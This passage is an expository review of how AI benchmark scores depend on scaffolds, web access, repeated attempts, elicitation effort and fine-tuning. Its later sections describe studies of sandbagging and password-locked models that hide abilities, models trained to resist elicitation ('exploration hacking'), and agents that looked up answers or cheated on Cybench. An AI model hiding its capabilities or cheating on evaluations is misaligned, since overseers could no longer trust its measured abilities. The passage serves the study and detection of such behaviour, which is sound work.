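Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effect of switching scaffolds with the effect of rerunning the same setup. They ran seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did a plain rerun. On a larger set of 447 tasks, run with four of the models, Claude Code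 and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

The choice of scaffold did have a real effect on some models' scores, but in opposite directions. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The gap coincided with answers that hit the output limit, which OpenCode does not ask the model to continue. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best in OpenCode, passing 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both runs, compared with 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent. For some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much.

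Liu and Han also calculated how large a difference such tests can detect. With 45 tasks, an evaluator would detect a true gap of a dozen points only about half the time, and many advertised gains from a better scaffold are smaller than that. With 445 tasks, the evaluator would detect a gap of about five points four times in five.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* also found that the choice of scaffold had a small effect on average. Across three models, three scaffolds and 642 tasks, the task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. A pass-or-fail result has a variance of at most 0.25, so the scaffold's 0.3% corresponds to a standard deviation between scaffolds of under three percentage points. One model, Inkling, was an exception and scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the others.

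Other benchmarks have larger exceptions. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39.2 points for a Qwen model. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex, while GLM-5.1's score stayed within one point across four scaffolds. Changing the scaffold often makes little difference, but it changes some models' scores greatly, and these results offer little basis for predicting which models will be affected.

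The causes can be mundane. Li and colleagues read through failed runs and found that the PI scaffold sets no time limit on commands, so 34 runs hung on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra did well with PI because it usually set its own time limits. The OpenHands scaffold ends a run after the same action fails repeatedly. It stopped 55 runs that way, and in 48 of them the model Kimi K3 kept sending the same incomplete edit.

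### One scaffold for all models or the best for each

An evaluator comparing two models can put both in one scaffold or give each the scaffold that suits it best. Write $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the weights of the two models and $h_0$ for the common scaffold. The two comparisons estimate different quantities:

$$\theta(w_1, h_0) - \theta(w_2, h_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_h \theta(w_1, h) - \max_h \theta(w_2, h)$$

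Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in the same four scaffolds on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, which makes it possible to work out both:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |
| Average of the four | 40.9% | 54.0% | −13.1 |
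| Best for each model | 57.1% | 60.3% | −3.2 |

These figures are noisy because each counts one run per task. If we treat the two models' results as independent, the standard error of each single-scaffold lead is about nine points. Claude's lead in OpenHands could easily be chance, and so could GPT's three-point lead when each model has its best scaffold. GPT's 30-point lead in PI is much too large to be chance.

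Testing every model in the same scaffold helps a company that already has a working agent and wants to know which model to plug into it. The result holds for that scaffold, so a company using PI should not rely on a test in OpenHands. Testing each model in its best scaffold suits a buyer who can choose both the model and the scaffold, or a safety team that wants to know how much a determined user could get out of each model. That comparison is a question of elicitation because it depends on how many scaffolds the evaluator tried and how carefully.

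OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed over this choice. OpenAI pointed out that it trains its models to keep their private reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so a scaffold that discards the reasoning tests a setup its customers rarely use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standardized approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. It also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep.

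Both positions are reasonable because they concern different quantities. The standard score partly measures how well a model manages its own memory, which is useful to know. But OpenAI is right that a common scaffold can handicap some models more than others, and a reader who treats 62.7% as a measure of GPT-6 Astra's ability to learn new games will underestimate that ability. ARC Prize has decided to publish both scores with labels.

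A developer's own scaffold is not always the best one for its model. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra in Codex on three benchmarks, and the model scored higher with another scaffold on each. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of the three but trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4.

### Internet access

Many benchmark tasks have answers online. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to repair bugs that programmers have already fixed in public projects, so an agent with web access can look up the repair. Liu and Han found that 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts in their early runs with web access fetched the published fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and started again offline.

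Internet access changes the estimand from the probability of solving a task to the probability of solving it or finding the answer. Let $f$ be the share of runs that find a published answer, $s_1$ the success rate in those runs and $s_0$ the success rate in the rest. Then

$$\theta_{\text{online}} = f s_1 + (1 - f)\, s_0$$

Suppose a model can solve 40% of the tasks unaided, finds the fix online 71% of the time regardless of difficulty, and always passes when it finds the fix. Its online score would be $0.71 + 0.29 \times 0.40$, or about 83%. This score depends on the date, because the model can find fixes for a larger share of tasks as people post more solutions, even if the model and the tasks stay the same. Discarding the runs that found an answer will not generally recover the offline score, because the remaining tasks are those whose answers were hard to find, and they may be harder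 or easier than the rest.

Estimates of how much agents' scores rise when they find leaked benchmark material online vary widely. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search the web on six public benchmarks and concluded that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%. It distinguished three kinds of leak, in which the agent finds information about the benchmark, the context of a question, or the answer itself. NIST cites a larger effect from the evaluation company Scale AI, which found that performance fell by about 15% when it blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

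The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, found that models had successfully looked up answers or otherwise cheated in at least 0.3% of its runs on Cybench, a set of security puzzles. That share presumably depends on how easy the answers are to find and how readily a model searches for them. Some evaluators allow internet access for legitimate reasons. The center says it did so on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software the tasks required.

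Blocking the web also has side effects. OpenCode downloads its search program the first time it needs it, so Liu and Han had to install it beforehand to keep the scaffold from failing offline. Working programmers also look things up, so an offline score may understate deployed performance. The online score on old bugs overstates it, because most users' bugs have no published fix. New tasks with web access would come closer to measuring what those users want to know. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft guidance calls internet access a particularly consequential choice. Whether a lookup should count as cheating depends on the rules of the task.

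### Repeated attempts

Evaluators often run a model several times on each task, and they can combine the results in at least three ways. Let $p(t)$ be the probability of success on task $t$, as before, and suppose that the $k$ attempts are independent. Then

$$\text{mean} = \mathbb{E}_t[\,p(t)\,], \qquad \text{any}_k = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\,1 - (1 - p(t))^k\,\right], \qquad \text{all}_k = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\,p(t)^k\,\right]$$

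Mean success is the average success rate over single attempts. The quantity $\text{any}_k$ is the share of tasks on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and $\text{all}_k$ is the share on which all $k$ succeed. All three are equal when $k = 1$.

Like the earlier pair of models that both scored 10%, two models that average 50% can differ greatly over repeated attempts. Model A always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. Model B has an even chance on every task. With eight attempts, B fails every time with probability $0.5^8$, which is about 0.4%:

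| | Mean success | At least one of 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

A programmer with a good set of tests, or anyone else who can easily recognize a right answer, would get far more from B by letting it try again. Someone who needs a job done correctly every night without supervision would prefer A, and could find out which jobs not to give it. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, makes the same argument for reporting how results vary between runs on each task, since targeted fixes are possible when failures fall on a fixed set of tasks but not when they are unpredictable.

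Real models fall between A and B. METR runs each of its tasks six times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each mixed task and its results on the others were certain, its average success rate would be 50%. Its average chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts would be 66.5%, and of succeeding in all eight, 33.5%. But six runs are too few to establish certainty. A model with a 90% chance of success on a task will succeed in all six runs more than half the time, so some of the "always" tasks probably have a success rate below 100%.

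The mean and $\text{all}_k$ are easy to confuse when a report gives only one of them. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet-analysis test correctly on all five attempts. Its mean accuracy must be between 62.5%, if it got the other questions wrong every time, and 91%, if every question was equally hard for it ($0.91^5 \approx 0.625$). Willison quotes an $\text{any}_k$ figure for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which solved 99.2% of a set of reverse-engineering tasks within four attempts. If the attempts were independent, its single-attempt average could have been as low as 70%.

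The choice of measure can also hide a scaffold's effect. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three scaffolds on 36 AI research tasks, with three attempts at each. Kimi-K2.7-Code's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.055 higher in its developer's scaffold than in Claude Code. For every model, the best-of-three score varied by at most 0.035 across scaffolds, because an occasional bad run lowers the average without changing the best result.

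More attempts help little when a model fails for the same reason each time. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested agents on everyday tasks, such as changing a password, with and without four hazards in their environment. These included misleading messages from other people and a tool error that left it unclear whether an action had gone through. Without the hazards, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93% of the tasks in one try. With all four, it passed 44%, even when it had four tries and only the best counted.

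## Elicited capability as the best score within a stated effort

A company's customers get its model in one configuration, but a determined attacker can try hundreds and keep whichever works best. Deployed performance is the expected score of the system as users receive it, with its ordinary scaffold and safeguards. Elicited capability is the best expected score within reach of a stated class of methods and a stated amount of effort:

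$$\theta_{\text{dep}} = \theta(S_0, C_0, D) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_{\text{el}}(\mathcal{M}, L) = \max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\; c(m) \le L}\; \theta(S_m, C_m, D)$$

Here $S_0$ and $C_0$ are the system and conditions that users get. A method $m$ is a way of setting up the model, with its own prompts, tools, scaffold and inference budget. $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of permitted methods, which may include fine-tuning (further training of the weights). $c(m)$ is the effort needed to find and run a method, in staff time and computation, and $L$ is the limit on that effort. The tasks and the scoring rule stay the same, since otherwise an evaluator could raise the maximum by marking more generously.

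Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of programming tasks in its public chat app. An engineer who spends a day giving it a command line gets 55%, and a team that spends a month on a custom scaffold gets 70%. The model's deployed performance is 40%. If nobody could have done better in the same time, its elicited capability is 55% for a day's work and 70% for a month's.

The maximum can only stay the same or rise as $L$ grows or $\mathcal{M}$ widens, so it has no fixed value until someone states both. Extra methods can raise it a lot. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites work by Glazunov and Brand in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times.

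### METR's 2024 guidelines

METR turned this idea into an explicit procedure in March 2024. It wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, without requiring the evaluator to do all of it. Thieves might do such work by fine-tuning a stolen model, and users of a public one will try many prompts. A developer might also have adjusted its model to fail the particular tasks in the test. Under METR's procedure, the evaluator does a moderate amount of elicitation, looks at the remaining failures and corrects those that more work would easily fix.

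The evaluator starts with basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and gives the model the best scaffold available. The next stage uses a development set, a group of tasks reserved for tuning. The evaluator looks for the most important causes of failure, tries to fix them and runs the tasks again, sorting the failures into three types:

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
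| Spurious | An easy fix exists and would work on nearly any set of tasks | A bug cuts off the task instructions |
| Real | There is no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but may cause trouble on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens |

An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot a spurious failure, and the model should err in the same direction each time. If a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, a little training could correct that. Poor judgment is the more likely problem if it overestimates the difficulty of some tasks and underestimates that of others. METR also counts refusals on ethical grounds as spurious, because a small amount of fine-tuning is likely to remove them.

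The evaluator stops tuning after fixing all the spurious failures and either addressing every major cause of failure or addressing the top five and finding that new ones keep appearing. The model then attempts a separate test set. The evaluator still corrects spurious failures there, by repairing the problem and rerunning the task, patching the run and continuing, or counting the run as a success. Real failures count as failures, and so do tradeoffs, unless the evaluator decided during development to treat them as spurious.

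These options can produce different scores from the same runs. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 test tasks, and that 15 of its failures are spurious, 10 are tradeoffs and 15 are real. If the evaluator fixes the spurious problems and 10 of those 15 tasks succeed on the rerun, the score is 70%. If the evaluator instead counts all 15 spurious failures as successes, the score is 75%, or 85% if the tradeoffs count as successes too.

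METR asks evaluators to read every test run that did not get full marks and record why it failed, so that an outsider can check how they classified the failures. A development score far above the test score suggests that the tuning has overfitted to the development tasks. Evaluators should also try the whole procedure on a familiar model, and perhaps on a "password-locked" model, which has been trained to hide an ability unless it is given a password. They may not use their discretion over reruns and exclusions to lower the total score, a rule aimed at developers who want their model to look harmless.

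At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. In a companion protocol, METR's test is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score, so a second team can check the claim by trying. The claim is weaker than saying the evaluators have found the maximum score, because it covers only improvements they know about.

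METR said it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the failure types behave as described, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only." In *Resources*, an accompanying overview, METR acknowledged that the score will be too low if an easily fixable limitation never shows up as a recognizable failure, and too high if the evaluator mistakes real failures for spurious ones, which gives the model a second attempt. If a model has a 50% chance on every task and the evaluator wrongly reruns one failure in five, its expected score rises to 55%.

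### METR's practice in 2026

METR still separates tuning from testing. It says its staff currently start by learning how a new model behaves, then use a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the larger test set, which takes about 1,000 runs. These would take about a day if nothing broke, but crashes, faulty tasks and manual checks for cheating usually stretch an evaluation to at least one or two weeks.

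The effort spent on elicitation varies. METR spent roughly one workday on each of the DeepSeek and Qwen models it evaluated in 2025 and listed this as a limitation, because a better scaffold might have brought out much more capability.

In February 2026, METR (2026) compared its general-purpose scaffolds, which critics often suspect of holding models back, with the developers' own products. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and has other copies of the model rate them. It measured the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time.

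Neither difference was statistically significant. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Claude's score in Claude Code was still rising near the limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated that test with 32 million, and the result barely changed. During the check, METR also found that the scoring had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks.

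This is decent evidence that METR had not overlooked a large, easy improvement for these two models. But it covers only one alternative scaffold for each, and METR thought minor changes to Claude Code, such as prompts that discourage the model from giving up early, could make agents moderately better.

### Matching the effort to an actor

An evaluator still has to decide how much effort is enough. The Google DeepMind paper sets the standard at the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but it concedes that there is always another way to improve a model and leaves the right amount as an open question.

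In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, further divides "bad actors" by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. Subject knowledge helps an actor write a good prompt and recognize a wrong answer. In the formula, each type of actor has its own $\mathcal{M}$ and $L$. A novice might have a chat window and a few evenings, while a well-funded group could build a scaffold, run many copies of the model together and hire a specialist to check the output. The same model therefore has a different elicited capability for each type of actor, and a safety team can compare each value with the harm that actor could do.

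This gives evaluators a reason to stop at a particular point, though they have to guess what the actor can do. The attacker also has an advantage that no pre-release test can fully reproduce, because a public model may stay in use for years while other people invent and publish new techniques. $L$ for an attacker next year may therefore be well above anything the evaluators could attempt today.

UK AISI's protocol is a checklist for making elicitation experiments reproducible. Its researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and guard against leaks between tuning and test tasks. They record failed techniques as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. The checklist also covers the less systematic work of writing prompts, building scaffolds and fixing obvious failures. UK AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and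 treats its advice on the craft as provisional. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

### Searching too little and rewarding luck

No evaluator can try every method in $\mathcal{M}$, so the estimate will be too low if the best one is left out. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, and found that better models were no less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, the gap between scaffolds grew on the harder questions. The paper also cites a gap of roughly 30 points between scaffolds that Pimpale and colleagues found for a single model on SWE-bench Verified. It argues that running even one alternative scaffold takes few resources and shows whether a score is fragile.

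Trying more setups creates the opposite error if the evaluator picks the best one and reports its score on the same tasks. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 setups on 100 tasks, and each setup has a true success rate of 50%. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100}$, or 5 percentage points, so some setups will score well above 50% by luck. Let $\kappa_K$ be the average value of the largest of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. For twenty it is about 1.87. If the errors are independent, the best score will average

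$$50 + 1.87 \times 5 \approx 59.3\%$$

even though no setup is better than any other.

In practice the errors are partly shared, because every setup uses the same weights on the same tasks. An easy batch of tasks raises all 20 scores without favoring any one setup. If success probabilities are evenly spread, as in Miller's simple case, and the same tasks are hard for every setup, then all the setups share a third of the variance, and the best score averages $50 + 1.87 \times 5 \times \sqrt{2/3}$, or about 57.6%.

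A fresh test set removes the bias. The evaluator picks the winner on the first 100 tasks, runs it on 100 new ones and reports only the second score. Luck on the first batch doesn't affect the second, so the new score averages 50%. Any single result still has a 95% margin of error of about ten points either way, which only more tasks or more runs can reduce.

Real setups differ in quality, and then both errors can occur together. Let the 20 true success rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same size as the chance error, and assume that both follow normal distributions and are independent. Hu and Tang's formulas imply that half of the winner's measured lead is real:

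| Quantity | Average value |
|---|---|
| Highest score on the development tasks | 63.2% |
| True success rate of the setup that got it | 56.6% |
| True success rate of the best of the 20 setups | 59.3% |

The development score overstates the chosen setup's performance by 6.6 points. Testing that setup on fresh tasks would correct the error and give 56.6% on average. This is still 2.7 points below the true maximum because the evaluator often can't identify the best setup from 100 noisy tasks. Testing only the chosen setup doesn't show whether another would have scored higher.

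Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, therefore define a different estimand, which describes the whole search. Let $\hat{m}_L$ be the setup that a particular search returns after spending $L$. The quantity is

$$\theta_{\text{proc}}(L) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\theta(S_{\hat{m}_L}, C_{\hat{m}_L}, D)\,\right]$$

where the average covers the choice of development tasks and any randomness in the search. In the example it is 56.6%. It can never exceed the elicited capability for the same methods and budget, and it has the advantage that an evaluator can estimate it without knowing the best possible setup. It answers a practical question: how well would someone do on new tasks after following this procedure?

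The selection bias shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Hu and Tang studied loops in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a fixed set of questions. After 11 to 20 rounds, the score on that set was inflated by 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

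Tests of agents often use few tasks because each run is expensive. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.3% on 15 customer-service tasks and 86.7% when the researchers reran the same setup. Its score varied by 20 points across four scaffolds. If four scaffolds were equally good, with true success rates near 70% and independent errors, choosing the best score on 15 tasks would add about 12 points by luck alone.

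Larger benchmarks inflate the top score less. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the joint leaders' 79.2% on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which had 173 entries on 500 tasks, was 0.9 points too high. They resampled the tasks, keeping each task's results together to preserve the correlation between entries. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. To check their correction, they ranked the entries on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

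Selection can also change the conclusion about whether tuning helped. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. When they scored the best prompt on the same questions used to choose it, the result was on average 1 to 3 points above their reference value. In mathematics with a random search, using this score to judge whether tuning had beaten the default prompt led to the right conclusion in only 21 of 44 cases. Not all of the gap is bias, because the reference averages over several prompts instead of taking the single best.

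A test set is no longer fresh once its scores are used to choose among candidates. For its memory benchmarks, *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) reports the best held-out score among the three candidates that did best in training, and warns that this selects partly on the held-out tasks. On one benchmark, the three scores ranged from 59.25% to 60.75% for the new method and from 48.25% to 53.25% for the competing method, so the choice of candidate did not affect which method scored higher.

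METR's advice to use the highest-performing version of a model or scaffold is sound if that version is chosen on the development set, but choosing it on the test set biases the score upward. This bias is a poor safety margin, even if a safety team would rather overestimate a dangerous capability than underestimate it, because it shrinks as the benchmark grows and its size doesn't indicate how much better the untried methods would have done.

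### How time and access limit the search

Outside evaluators rarely choose $\mathcal{M}$ and $L$ freely, because the developer decides what they may do with the model and the release date limits how long they have.

In 2024, METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but after about ten days it could not confidently put an upper bound on what they could do. A little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when the time ran out. By the test in METR's own guidelines, another team could probably have improved the score.

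*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In that time, evaluators can usually run existing tests and basic prompts, but they can't build a custom scaffold, design new tests or rerun failed ones. Longer access may delay a release, however, and the developer may keep changing the model until the tested version no longer matches the released one.

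The score depends on the evaluator's kind of access as well as the time spent. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the output, sometimes with the safeguards off. "Grey-box" access can add fine-tuning and the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, which allow more precise estimates from fewer runs. With "white-box" access, the evaluator can inspect the model's internal workings. Someone who stole the weights could use more methods than an evaluator with black-box access, so the evaluator's best score can understate what the thief could achieve.

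Charnock and colleagues note that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can show whether it failed because it reached the limit of its ability or because it declined to try. Better access can also prevent overestimates, because evaluators with more time and context can repeat a surprising result before reporting it. Developers worry, with some reason, that outsiders might leak trade secrets or details of safeguards, but Charnock and colleagues think controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and on-site work can manage most of that risk.

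Outside evaluators gained more access to models during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same systems that its own risk assessors use. They had no access to customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic gives its other outside evaluators less access, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

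OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the project, the assessors can see training data, source code and versions of a model saved during training. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

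In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the projects were very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them. These first projects deal mainly with whether models work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them, so the longer stays may not improve estimates of the models' maximum capability.

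## Fine-tuning and the line between revealing and teaching

Unlike prompts, tools and scaffolds, fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model tested is strictly a different model. A training procedure $A$, which includes choices such as the number of passes through the examples, uses training examples $T$ to turn the weights $w$ into new weights $w' = A(w, T)$. The evaluator then measures $\theta(w')$, with the tasks and other conditions fixed, but often reports the result as a fact about $w$.

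Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that a model already has or teach it a new one. The difference is like that between a retired pianist, who may need an afternoon's practice to play a sonata again, and a beginner, who needs years of lessons. A few examples might stop a model from writing its answers in a format that the scoring software rejects, and the higher score would then be a better measure of what the original model could do. But an evaluator who trained a model on the answers to the test would learn almost nothing about the original.

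Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches a new one also affects who else could get the same result. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to reveal an existing ability, whereas teaching a new one takes more information. Scores from before and after training aren't enough to tell the two cases apart, because both kinds of model can start at the same low score and finish at the same high one.

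### Models with a known hidden ability

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary model could do before its fine-tuning, so it is hard to check whether a method has revealed an ability or taught it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding abilities themselves. They trained capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows how much ability is hidden. The researchers then fine-tuned each model without using the password and measured how much of that performance came back:

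$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{password}} - s_{\text{locked}}}$$

For example, a model that scores 10% when locked, 60% with the password and 55% after fine-tuning has a recovery of 90%.

The main experiments used models with about seven billion parameters and four tasks: writing code, solving math problems, explaining errors in code, and answering the multiple-choice exam MMLU. On tasks with long answers, training many times on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. Scores for explaining errors rose quickly but leveled off well below the score with the password, probably because the model could not imitate the reference explanations closely.

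Poor demonstrations limited how much performance fine-tuning recovered, even when there were many of them. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password. Evaluators can therefore underestimate a new model if they fine-tune it on an older model's answers.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder version as a contest. In the final game, one team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they hid some of their ability, and another team had to find those two. The sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were both made from Llama 3.3 70B, and both revealed their hidden ability when given a password. Cedar underperformed on many tests, while Oak did so only on Intercode CTF, a set of security puzzles.

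The second team classified only two of the five models correctly, even after it was allowed to fine-tune them. Fine-tuning worked much better for restoring hidden performance than for identifying the models that had it. Training on one correct demonstration of the relevant test restored the hidden performance of both Cedar and Oak, although the researchers did not try this on Oak's security puzzles until after the game. Training the models only to stop refusing restored no hidden performance and lowered most scores.

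The recovery could also exceed 100%. Cedar always finished above its password score. Oak gained about 35 points on the security puzzles, although the password raised its score by only 13. The other 22 points might be ability that the password did not unlock, or something Oak learned from the demonstration. Some could be luck, because the method kept the training round that scored highest on the evaluation itself. Ordinary models improved too. One that was not hiding any ability gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, so a gain after fine-tuning does not show that a model was hiding ability.

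Deliberately locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for some other reason, because the lock can be a simple rule about a password. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back during reinforcement learning. These models resisted attempts to bring out their abilities through reinforcement learning, so a score after such training can still understate what a model can do.

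### How few examples suffice

If one demonstration raises a model's score on thousands of varied programming problems, the model must already have had most of the ability, since a single solution contains too little information to teach it. Donoway and colleagues explain that one example is enough to show the model which kind of answer a task calls for. For instance, a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". *Bits That Count*, which measures such effects across several model families, also finds that a single example can sometimes unlock a large share of a model's maximum performance.

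Tic-tac-toe, which Taylor and colleagues included in their tests, is a counterexample. Training on one demonstration raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, whether or not they had been hiding anything. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the demonstrated moves. The training taught a sequence of moves, and the score doesn't show how well the model would play against another opponent.

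The test can also miss an existing ability. The locked models needed hundreds of MMLU examples to recover an ability they certainly had. How many examples count as "few" therefore depends on how much each one conveys and how varied the benchmark is.

### Whether the gain carries over

Memorizing a sequence of tic-tac-toe moves shouldn't help a model with anything else, so evaluators can check whether scores also rise on tasks left out of the training. Training Cedar on tic-tac-toe produced no significant gain on the other tests, but training it on one GPQA Diamond answer raised its score by 17 points on the security puzzles and 41 points on tic-tac-toe.

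Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that training on examples from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and that a model locked on both code and mathematics improved at both after training on either. The improvement often carried over even when each subject had its own password. This may be because models learn "give the right answer" more easily than "give the right answer in biology".

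A lack of carry-over is weak evidence that a model has no hidden ability. Oak was hiding real ability on the security puzzles, but training it on a question from BIG-Bench Hard raised its score on that benchmark by 7 points without improving its score on the puzzles. Carry-over is also weak evidence that a model does have a hidden ability, because teaching can carry over too, just as learning algebra helps students with new physics problems. A smaller Llama model that was hiding nothing gained 10 points on part of BIG-Bench Hard after training on one programming answer, the same gain as from training on that part directly.

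### What the same gain costs a model without the ability

Another approach is to give the same training to a comparison model that lacks the ability. If both models need equally little training to learn the skill, as they did with tic-tac-toe, the training probably taught it. If the comparison model needs far more, the original model probably had a head start.

The cost can be a number of examples or an amount of computation, but Donoway and colleagues measure it in bits of information. Before each training step, they record the model's surprise at the correct answer. In bits, this is $\ell_i = -\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer for example $i$. Let $L$ be the average surprise on new examples once training has finished. The "excess description length" is

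$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

This adds up how much worse the model was at each step than at the end of training. Suppose two models each train on 100 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and finish at 0.2 bits. The first drops to 0.2 after one example, so its total is 1.8 bits. The second improves evenly over the whole set, so its total is about 90 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second took in about 50 times as much information.

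The measure has a safeguard against memorization. If the researchers shuffle the answers at random, the total falls to about zero, because memorizing shuffled answers doesn't help with new questions.

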